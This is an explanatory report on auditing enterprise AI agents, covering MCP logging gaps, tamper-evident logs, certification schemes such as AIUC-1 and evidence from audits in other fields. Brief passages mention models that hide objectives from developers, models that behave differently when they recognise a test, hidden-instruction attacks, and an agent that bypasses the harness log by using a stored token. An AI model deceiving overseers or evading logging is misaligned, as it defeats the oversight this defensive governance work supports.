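Duraphe argues in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP has improved control over agents' access but "lacks built-in tracing and logging standards". The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, published the analysis on its website on 30 September 2026. The MCP specification supports most of the criticism, though it does contain a convention for tracing.

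| What the accountant needs | What MCP's July 2026 version provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier across services | Standard names and formats for trace fields | Any duty to send them |
| A log of what the server did | Log messages that a client can request | Required contents, and a future, since the maintainers plan to remove the feature |
| The name of the agent that called | An optional client name and version | Any check that the name is true |
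| A permanent number for each call | A request ID | Any guarantee that the number is unique over time |

The tracing convention mostly records existing practice. According to Model Context Protocol, the official C# library and others already used these fields. Model Context Protocol (2026) states that standardizing the field names should let a single trace follow a tool call from the user's application through the server to everything the server calls. That works only if every program along the way supports the convention, which MCP does not require of servers.

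Investigators can't rely on request IDs alone to trace an agent's actions. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) bars a client from using the same ID for two requests that are both awaiting a reply, but allows it to reuse the ID later. If the connection breaks, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to send the request again under a new ID. A refund whose confirmation got lost could therefore appear in the log as two unrelated requests. The July revision also removed the session number that used to group an agent's calls, so the shop needs its own trace ID or case number to link them.

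The client's name is equally weak evidence, because any program can call itself `refund-agent-3`. Under the specification, the name is meant for display, logging and debugging, and should not be used for security decisions. A reliable record must use the identity in the agent's signed access token.

The case for leaving logging out of MCP is reasonable. A writer for the AAIF, the Linux Foundation body that now oversees the protocol, welcomes the removal because MCP works best with a narrow job. The maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry as a replacement, which can cover databases and web services as well as agents. But OpenTelemetry doesn't yet define a full audit record either, so each company still has to design one. Prakash and colleagues found the same gap in health care, where US law requires audit controls but nobody has standardised records of agents' tool calls or policy decisions.

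MCP's maintainers listed audit trails among the needs of enterprises in their March 2026 roadmap and expected most of the enterprise work to become optional extensions, according to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported that this work had consisted mostly of improvements to authorisation. None of the roadmap's five new priority areas is named for auditing, although the planned work on agent identity should make it easier to establish whom an agent acted for.

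### Why a tidy log can mislead

An auditor has to check separately whether a log is complete, accurate, unaltered and informative, because a log can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

| Property | How the refund log could lack it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent paid one refund through a route that the harness doesn't record | Compare the log with the bank's list of payments |
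| Accuracy | The record shows £40, but the payment service sent 40p | Take the amount from the service that moved the money |
| Integrity | An employee later changed the payee's name | Use tamper-evident storage |
| Explanatory value | Every entry is true, but none shows what the model received | Try to explain past mistakes from the log alone |

Comparing the log with the bank's list is the best of these checks for payments, because the harness doesn't produce the bank's list. If the bank shows 2,000 refunds and the log shows 1,988, the agent or someone else made 12 refunds that aren't in the log. Deleted files and leaked documents are harder to check, since there may be no independent list to compare with the log.

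The shop can also make its audit log more complete by writing two records for each payment. The harness stores the first before it calls the payment service, and doesn't make the call if it can't store that record. It stores the second when the result arrives. If only the first record exists, the payment may or may not have gone through, so an employee should check before the agent tries again.

A complete and accurate log can still fail to explain an incident. In the purchasing attack that six security agencies described, the entries looked normal because the attacker used the agent's genuine credentials. The text that reached the agent, and its source, would have revealed more than the payment details.

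### Making later changes visible

A dishonest employee or an attacker may want to rewrite the log. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same fingerprint as the original.

The logging software calculates each record's fingerprint from the record and the fingerprint before it:

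```text
h_i = H(h_(i−1) + r_i)
```

Here `r_i` is record number `i`, `H` is the hash function, `h_i` is the resulting fingerprint, and `+` joins two texts. In this example, someone changes the amount in record 2 from £45 to £25. The fingerprints are invented and shortened.

| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: £40 on order 48213 | 7e2a | 7e2a |
| 2: £45 on order 48377 | c19f | 5d80 |
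| 3: £12 on order 48402 | 03bd | f611 |

A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint after the change, and the new chain would look consistent. The shop therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If the auditor received 03bd last night and the log now ends in f611, somebody has changed it. Until the next fingerprint goes out, someone can alter the newest records unnoticed, so sending fingerprints hourly leaves up to an hour of records exposed.

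The chain protects only what the software put into it. An agent that finds a stored token and sends a request straight to the cloud provider leaves no record in the harness's log, and the remaining records still form a valid chain. The chain also preserves false entries, such as a record of £40 when the customer received 40p.

### Reasons that a model gives

Many harnesses also store the model's own explanation, such as "The customer reported a cracked kettle, so a refund is due". This text can help an investigator decide where to look, but it doesn't prove why the agent acted. An explanation written afterwards, like the apology from PocketOS's agent, may be only a plausible story based on the same transcript staff can read. Reasoning written before the action is better evidence because it could have influenced the action, but it may leave out what mattered. Prakash and colleagues cite an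 Anthropic study in which models appeared to share their developers' aims while keeping other objectives.

A controlled rerun gives stronger evidence. The shop could connect the agent to a copy of the payment system and run the kettle case 20 times with the original input and 20 times with `refundable: false` added. If the agent issues the refund every time with the original input and almost never with the added value, the missing value very probably caused the wrong refund, whatever reason the model gave.

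This requires the exact text the model received, and the supplier must still offer the same model version. The copy must also be realistic, since Kumar and Jha point to evaluations in which models behaved differently when they classified the situation as a test.

### Privacy, storage and access

The most useful parts of a record are often the most sensitive. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that an engineer can usually diagnose a slow database query without reading the data, but has to read the prompt and response to diagnose a model's bad answer. In the refund shop, the prompt and response may include a customer's address or a complaint about her health. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave prompts and messages out of the record unless a developer chooses to include them. This default protects customers' privacy, but it omits the evidence that explained the second kettle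 refund.

As one compromise, the shop can keep the messages in a separate store that few people can open, and put only their fingerprints in the log. It can then delete a customer's messages without breaking the chain. It should add a random value to each message before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the message. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by comparing fingerprints.

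Storing full records can cost little. If the agent handles 2,000 refunds a day, with three model calls per refund and 32 kilobytes of text per call, six months of full records take up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Agents that process images or long documents need far more storage.

A person who spent five minutes on each record would need 167 hours to check one day's 2,000 refunds, so auditors rely on samples and automatic comparisons. If 12 of the 2,000 refunds are wrong, a random sample of 100 has only a 46 per cent chance of including at least one of them. An automatic comparison of every refund with its order would find all the duplicates in seconds.

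Outside auditors also need access, which the shop may not be able to give. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier holds the prompts and may refuse to share them, to protect other customers or to keep its own instructions secret. The shop has to settle access in the contract, because after an incident the supplier may have a reason to refuse. The auditor's independence from both companies also matters.

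### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include AI used to select job applicants or judge whether a person can repay a loan. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that screens the shop's job applicants probably would.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
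| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. It specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. For other systems, it doesn't require a hash chain or most of the fields in the sample record. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. A deployer that discovers a problem after eight months may find that the logs are gone.

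These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the high-risk rules. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Do better records speed up detection and diagnosis?

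An investigator with a linked trace probably finds a fault sooner than one with three separate logs, but there is little published evidence of how much sooner. Prakash and colleagues simulated hospitals that managed their agents in different ways. Hospitals using the team's own framework, which includes audit logging, had 56 to 63 per cent fewer incidents than those with no governance. But the team assumed the probability of each event and the rate at which each approach would detect it, so the result depends on those assumptions and can't confirm them. The framework also combines logging with identity checks and limits on agents' actions, so the result doesn't show how much logging contributed.

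A fairly simple experiment could test whether linked traces help engineers diagnose failures. Researchers could plant 20 known faults in an agent, such as a dropped field or an outdated rule, and give one group of engineers ordinary logs and another group linked traces. They would then compare how long each group took and how often it found the true cause. Detection needs a separate test, because a detailed trace doesn't help if nobody looks at it. OpenAI took more than two months to tell the Australian government about its agent's access to the Medicare portal, but the public accounts don't establish whether poor records, slow review or a late decision to report caused the delay.

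Faster detection can save a lot of money, but it doesn't prevent the first mistake. If the dropped `refundable` value leads to three duplicate refunds of £40 a day, a shop that checks its payments monthly loses £3,600 before it notices, while one that checks daily loses £120. To prevent that first £120 loss, the shop would need a control that acts before the payment, such as a rule in the payment system against refunding the same order twice.

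## What does certification of an AI agent establish?

A shop that buys an AI support agent usually can't inspect the supplier's logs or attack the agent to see how it fails, so it may ask for a certificate instead. Suppliers most often mention ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, which cover different things. An agent from a supplier that holds all three could still make mistakes, such as refunding the wrong customer.

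### Process, controls and product

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an accredited certification body first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then checks whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the certification bodies, including their competence. An auditor might ask who approves a new agent and read the records of past approvals without ever running the agent.

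SOC 2 is a report by an independent auditor under rules from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. According to Fini, which sells support agents, a Type II report covers whether a supplier's security controls worked over a stated period. For example, the auditor might check whether 25 of the employees who left during the year lost access to customer data on time. The report can list exceptions, so a buyer has to read it as well as check that it exists.

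AIUC-1 covers a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements on subjects from data policies to tool calls.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type II | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The organisation's management of AI | Security controls over a past period | A named agent and the controls around it |
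| Examiner | An accredited certification body | An independent auditor | An auditor that AIUC accredits, plus AIUC's own testers |
| Timing | Every three years, with yearly checks | Each report covers one stated period | Controls yearly, tests at least quarterly |
| A question it could answer | Does the supplier assess the risks before an agent may pay refunds? | Did the supplier restrict staff access to payment settings all year? | Does this agent refuse a refund that it has no authority to pay? |

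### One AIUC-1 assessment

Suppose a supplier wants AIUC-1 certification for a support agent that answers questions and looks up orders but can't move money. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor.

1. The supplier chooses which agent to put forward, and with which tools and data.
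2. AIUC collects the supplier's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and looks for gaps.
3. AIUC helps the supplier to close the gaps.
4. AIUC tests the agent with attacks and difficult cases. It looks for leaked data, invented answers, harmful replies and unsafe tool calls.
5. An outside auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says this includes production code, configuration and logs.
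6. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.
7. AIUC repeats its tests at least every quarter, and the supplier must renew the certificate each year.

AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Two agents certified six months apart may therefore have met different requirements, so a buyer has to ask which version each one met.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, uses the example of an unauthorised refund to show how the requirements work together. Under one requirement, the supplier must restrict unsafe tool calls. It can meet this requirement by showing that the agent may use only approved tools, that software checks each call's arguments, that payments have limits and that a log records every call. Under a second requirement, outside testers try to make the agent take unauthorised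 actions.

Human approval of sensitive tool calls is optional, so a certified agent may pay refunds without it. Letting users pause or stop the agent is also optional. According to a consultancy's AWS listing, there are 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones, so the list of controls in the audit report is more useful than the certificate.

The requirements deal most directly with authority errors and less with semantic errors. The tests for invented answers should catch an agent that makes up a returns policy, but none of the 51 requirements sets a minimum share of tasks that an agent must complete correctly. An agent could stay within its permissions and limits, pass, and still refund the whole order when only the lid was broken.

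Published results give buyers little help in estimating how often an agent will fail. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that this confirmed their robustness. That is an average of 417 tests per category, and even passing all 417 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.7 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real conversations. Attacks used in testing are deliberately harder than most customers' questions, so the failure rate in use could be much lower, though it could be higher for mistakes that nobody thought to test.

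### Who profits from the certificate

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, considers the incentives this creates the most important question about the scheme. He compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and inflated some ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC is a private company with investors to repay. Fortune (2025) reported that it raised $15 million in 2025 and that its backers include a co-founder of the AI laboratory Anthropic.

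The auditors have their own reasons to be lenient, because the supplier chooses its auditor and audit firms compete for repeat business. The same is true of SOC 2, but the AICPA, which sets the SOC 2 rules, doesn't sell the insurance. BSI, a certification company that audits operational controls for AIUC-1, is accredited by three outside bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 work, but by AIUC itself for AIUC-1.

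AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money when a certified agent failed. The strength of that incentive depends on who pays the claims. If a partner insurer paid them and AIUC earned only a commission on each policy sold, the partner would bear most of the loss from a bad certificate. AIUC would still have some reason to be strict, because the partner could drop it after too many claims, but the incentive would be weaker and slower to take effect.

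Competition could push standards down as well. Klaimee, another startup, offers to score, certify and insure an agent within 24 hours, using public data, 30 questions about governance and more than 100 test attacks. An agent that passed 100 tests in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Unless buyers or insurers can tell the certificates apart, a supplier that wants one for its website may prefer one that takes a day to one that takes eight weeks.

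AIUC is open about its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should inform a bank's judgement and never replace it, and that relying on a few assessors can create false confidence.

### Tying the evidence to one deployment

Even a strict assessment of a supplier's agent leaves out the buyer's set-up, such as the access token the buyer issues. AIUC acknowledges this limit and wants banks to check each use of an agent in the environment where it runs. Two proposals from 2026 offer a structure for such checks.

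World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). A company keeps one profile for each deployment, so the same agent has two profiles if it does two jobs. Each profile has seven sections. For the refund agent, they might begin like this:

| Section | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and scope | Handles refunds; never changes prices |
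| Operating context | Reads the order system; serves customers in Britain |
| Authority and consequential events | Pays up to £50; a manager approves anything larger |
| Controls and enforcement | The payment service rejects larger refunds without an approval number |
| Evaluation evidence | Results on 500 past cases, with this model and these prompts |
| Monitoring, incidents and changes | Daily comparison with the bank's list of payments |
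| Sign-offs and renewal | The head of customer service; review after any new tool |

The fifth section connects evidence to a deployment. The company must record which configuration produced each result and gather new evidence before it gives the agent more authority. The Forum also warns that several agents can together break a company's policies even if each one is certified individually.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a test of the controls themselves. An evaluator scores an agent from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored and replayable) on 12 dimensions, including authority, tool safety and behaviour on failure. The agent should score at least 3 on its high-risk dimensions before it goes live.

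In Sure's main example, a finance agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but a control must hold it and store a receipt with the requester's identity, the policy version and the reason. The evaluator then adds the approval and repeats the request, which should now go through. This second run detects a control that blocks every payment, which would pass the first run.

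Neither proposal comes with evidence that it works. The Forum drew on workshops and interviews, and it describes faster deployment and lower risk as outcomes that the profile is "intended" to deliver. Most of Sure's scores rise from 1 or 2 to 4 with the CAGE-1 controls, but they come from an invented scenario. He suggests trying the method on three to five agents but reports no such trial. A useful trial would have two teams score the same agent separately to see whether they agree, and then check whether low scores predict later failures.

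### A certified agent gains a payment tool and a new model

Suppose AIUC tests the support agent on 1 March. On 2 March the supplier lets it pay refunds and moves it to a new model. The certificate has not expired, but part of the evidence behind it no longer describes the agent in use.

| Evidence from the original assessment | After adding the payment tool | After changing the model |
|---|---|---|
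| The order system blocks access to other customers' orders | Still applies | Still applies |
| Policy on keeping customer data | Applies if it also covers payment data | Applies if the new model's supplier accepts the same terms |
| Limits on tools | Covers order searches only | Still applies if software outside the model enforces the limits |
| Tests of tool calls | No evidence on payments | Needs repeating |
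| Tests with hidden instructions | Needs repeating, because an attack could now move money | Needs repeating |
| Tests for invented answers | Needs new cases about refunds | Needs repeating |
| Plan for handling failures | Needs steps for stopping and recovering payments | Mostly still applies |

When an agent's model is replaced, evidence about the ordinary software around it usually still applies. For example, a payment service that rejects every refund above £50 will do so whichever model sends the request. But evidence about the old model's choices can't be relied on for the new one, because the new model may follow a hidden instruction that the old one ignored.

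The supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid because it covers the process for approving such changes. The supplier's last SOC 2 report still describes the period it covered, but the auditor never examined the payment tool.

AIUC-1 deals with part of the problem by requiring the supplier to list the changes that need formal approval, including a new model or a new workflow for users, and to test them internally before release. However, the supplier produces this evidence itself. The next outside test might not come until about 1 June, and at 2,000 a day the agent could issue more than 180,000 refunds by then.

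In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends reassessment after any material change, such as a new model, new tools or new authority to make transactions. It prefers to repeat only the affected tests if someone can show that the rest of the system hasn't changed. Under that approach, the supplier would repeat most of the last four rows of the table before the first refund. The shop can ask for this in its contract, along with notice of each change.

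### Outside audits in law and policy

Most political proposals for outside audits concern the companies that develop the most capable models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Only the signatories made commitments, so a shop that builds its refund agent on one of their models has no new duties under the accord.

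Two California bills address who audits or certifies AI systems. The version of AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, but it wouldn't require any company to have an audit. An early version of SB 813, also from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had an incentive to seek it because it would have given them a defence in some lawsuits.

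The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, addresses firms that deploy agents more directly. Its June 2026 draft practices for banks and other financial institutions discuss independent checks, shared audits and certificates from suppliers. The practices are not binding, and institutions can choose among them. None of these measures would require an ordinary retailer to get its refund agent certified, so for now the pressure to do so comes mainly from customers and insurers.

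### Do certificates inform buyers or reward paperwork?

A certificate can help a buyer who can't test an agent. AIUC-1 requires attacks on the actual agent, which a small business would struggle to arrange, and its quarterly tests should catch some problems that a yearly document review would miss. Preparing for the assessment may also improve the agent, whether or not any buyer reads the report, because the supplier has to close the gaps AIUC finds.

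On the other hand, a supplier may learn to pass the assessment without making its agent any safer. It can leave its riskiest tool out of scope, and AIUC helps it prepare before testing the agent. Some requirements also accept documents as evidence. Under the two on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, a supplier must "implement or document" its guardrails. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind these two and the safety requirements, and to ask which tools, model versions and data the audit covered.

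Data on failures could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers would need to know how often certified and uncertified agents cause losses per thousand actions on similar work. A simple comparison would make certification look more effective than it is, because careful suppliers are more likely to apply for it. A fairer comparison would be between newly certified agents and those whose suppliers have applied and are still waiting.

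Detecting whether certified agents have fewer serious incidents would take a large study. If 4 per cent of uncertified agents and 2 per cent of certified ones had a serious incident each year, a study would need to follow roughly 1,100 agents in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Insurers can see both test results and claims, so they could start with the smaller question of whether agents that fail more tests go on to cause more losses. If they don't, a good score mostly reflects the supplier's skill at preparing for the test.

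## Have standards and audits reduced failures in other fields?

There is little direct evidence on whether standards make AI agents fail less, but researchers have studied standards and audits in several other fields. The table introduces four cases.

| Case | What changed | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist | Surgical teams work through 19 checks | Patients before and after the change | Deaths and complications |
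| ISO 9001 | Companies adopt a standard for managing quality | Adopters and similar companies without it | Survival, growth and injuries |
| Cyber Essentials | Organisations certify five basic security controls | Certified and uncertified organisations | Insurance claims and users' opinions |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, India | Auditors no longer depend on the plants they audit | Plants chosen at random for the old or new system | Accuracy of reports, and pollution |

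These cases are analogies. They can help explain what a standard needs to work, but a fall in surgical deaths doesn't predict how many wrong refunds a control on an AI agent would prevent.

### Surgical checklists on paper and in use

The World Health Organization (WHO) designed its surgical checklist to reduce major complications, including those from avoidable errors such as operating on the wrong patient. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, Haynes and colleagues compared patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with patients who had it afterwards. Deaths fell by 47 per cent and complications by 36 per cent, according to the paper *Surgical checklists*. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a study of two hospitals in Tehran, puts the fall in major complications in the Haynes study at about 4 per cent. If this means percentage points, complications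 fell from about 11 per cent of patients to 7 per cent.

In 2014 Urbach and colleagues made a similar comparison in Ontario, Canada, with 109,341 patients before the checklist and 106,360 afterwards, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths fell by only 8.5 per cent, which could be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a 47 per cent fall. Even if only one patient in 1,000 had died before the checklist, a fall of that size would have cut deaths from about 109 to 56, a gap that chance would very rarely produce.

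Ontario's hospitals may have formally adopted the checklist while many teams skipped it or ticked the boxes without making the checks. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47 per cent when teams make the checks and has no effect otherwise, making them in 18 per cent of operations would produce Ontario's 8.5 per cent reduction in deaths.

The checklist may also never have had such a large effect. Hospitals in a trial may improve for other reasons, such as extra training or staff knowing that researchers are watching, and a before-and-after comparison includes those improvements in the checklist's measured effect. Ontario's teams may also have been making most of the checks already, which would leave less to gain.

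Studies that record actual use find fewer deaths where teams follow the checklist. In an Ethiopian survey, *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, 17 per cent of the sites using it recorded a death, against 43 per cent of the others. The teaching hospital's checklist for heart surgery was associated with 62 per cent fewer deaths. But teams may skip the checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die, and sites that use it may also have better staff and equipment. *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality* (Gama, Backman and Oliveira, 2022) examined urgent bowel operations in Ottawa and recorded whether teams completed the checklist and, if not, why. Similar records for the whole province would help to settle the dispute.

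*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, found that results elsewhere vary too. In an American study of 6,935 patients, the infection rate after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but the overall death rate barely changed. The study reported nine outcomes, so one could look significant by chance. The hospitals had also introduced team training and coaching, which may explain some of the improvement.

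### Do careful companies choose certification?

ISO 9001, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, covers how an organisation manages its work. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. Surviving adopters also grew faster in sales, employment and payroll. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not, so the evidence of benefit is weakest for injuries, the outcome closest to safety.

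Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, which is called a *selection effect*. The hypothetical example below shows how large a false benefit this can create. Suppose well-run companies apply for certificates more often than badly run ones, and that 2 per cent of well-run companies and 6 per cent of badly run ones have a serious accident each year, whether or not they hold a certificate.

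| | Well-run companies | Badly run companies | Serious accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 800 | 200 | 28 | 2.8% |
| Uncertified | 200 | 800 | 52 | 5.2% |

Certified companies have 46 per cent fewer accidents, although the certificate has no effect at all.

Levine and Toffel tried to avoid this problem by matching companies that adopted ISO 9001 with non-adopters that had a similar estimated chance of adopting it in a given year. That chance averaged about 0.6 per cent. In the example, perfect matching would compare well-run companies only with each other, and the false benefit would disappear. But business records rarely show whether managers take safety seriously, so some of the difference between adopters and non-adopters may remain.

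The difference in survival biases the comparison in the opposite direction. If the most dangerous non-adopters go out of business, they drop out of the injury figures, and the remaining non-adopters look safer than the original group. The comparison would then understate any benefit from the standard.

Any effect of a quality standard on injuries is also a side effect. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) argues that a programme that improves a company's internal practices can have benefits beyond its stated aim. An AI management certificate might have similar benefits, but a company would learn more by measuring wrong refunds directly.

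### What fewer insurance claims can show

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme meant to protect organisations from common, unsophisticated attacks over the internet. Its five controls cover firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests. Certificates last a year.

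At the scheme's tenth anniversary, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The UK government's text of her speech presents this as proof that the scheme works. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. The earlier figure, based on claims in 2022, was 80 per cent.

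This large difference could reflect a real benefit, but part of it could be a selection effect, and insurance claims are an imperfect count of attacks. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports that the free policy covers losses up to £25,000 and that some users already have higher cover elsewhere. After a serious attack, such an organisation might claim on its other policy, and the free policy's insurer would receive no claim. The comparison group holds the same policy without a certificate, and if these organisations paid for it, they may have done so because they expected to need it.

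The evaluation doesn't settle whether the scheme reduces successful attacks. The evaluators didn't count them, because attacks may be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them. Instead, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Most users (82 per cent) were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Among users who answered a question about incidents in their supply chain, 8 per cent had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage that risk, 35 per cent had not, and 57 per cent couldn't tell.

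Users also rated how fully they would have introduced each control without the scheme, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, certification changed little. Pye Tait Consulting suspects they were overconfident, and this is supported by the experience of one large employer, which the scheme alerted to 500 to 600 end-of-life machines that it said nobody would otherwise have been watching.

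The academic research that the evaluation cites gives better evidence on the controls, but doesn't test the certificate. In 2015, Such and colleagues found that the controls dealt with 99 per cent of the 200 internet vulnerabilities they examined. In 2019 they studied 20 small and medium-sized companies with 137 vulnerabilities between them. The controls fully dealt with 69 per cent, partly dealt with 29 per cent and missed 1.5 per cent. Neither study measured breaches, and an attacker may need only one remaining weakness. As with certified agents, a fairer test would compare breaches among newly certified organisations with breaches among applicants still waiting.

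Many businesses also use the controls without holding a certificate. In a 2023 government survey, a fifth of businesses reported using all five controls, while The Record puts the share of eligible organisations with a certificate at under 1 per cent. Many uncertified businesses may therefore have much the same protection as certified ones, so comparing the two groups would understate the controls' usefulness. Organisations certified to another standard can still lack some of the controls. Pye Tait Consulting found 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but had never held Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42 per cent met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

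### What happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit?

In Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the required measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

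Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
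3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The repeat measurements showed widespread false reporting under the old system. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, and the new system reduced this clustering but did not end it.

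| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so a change of firms can't explain the result.

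Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why. When inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. A few extremely dirty plants also affect the average, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that these extreme readings were genuine.

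Random assignment makes selection a much smaller problem here than in the studies of certificates. The main uncertainty is which of the four changes mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that pay helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once, so there was no randomised comparison of the bonus. The experiment also lasted only two years, and in a longer one the engineers might start to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator was also unusually committed. It joined the study from the start, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, and already punished severe violations.

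Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, although they call these figures tentative.

### What a standard seems to need

Four conditions recur in these cases. The last column suggests what each might mean for the refund agent.

| Condition | Evidence | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| People really use the standard | Low real use could explain Ontario's weak result | The payment service refuses any refund without a completed policy check |
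| Someone can measure the outcome | Engineers could repeat pollution readings, but most Cyber Essentials users couldn't tell whether supply-chain incidents had fallen | Staff count wrong and unauthorised refunds per 1,000 |
| Someone independent checks the auditor | False reports fell sharply in Gujarat | Another tester repeats a random fifth of the assessor's tests |
| Bad results have consequences | The dirtiest plants faced the harshest penalties and made the largest cuts | The agent loses its payment tool until it passes again |

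Four cases can't prove that every condition is necessary, but Duflo and colleagues give reasons why the parts of their reform may depend on each other. Higher fees alone would do little, because an auditor could keep the extra money and still write a false report. Repeat measurements alone would also be weak, because plants that still chose their own auditors would continue to favor those known to be lenient.

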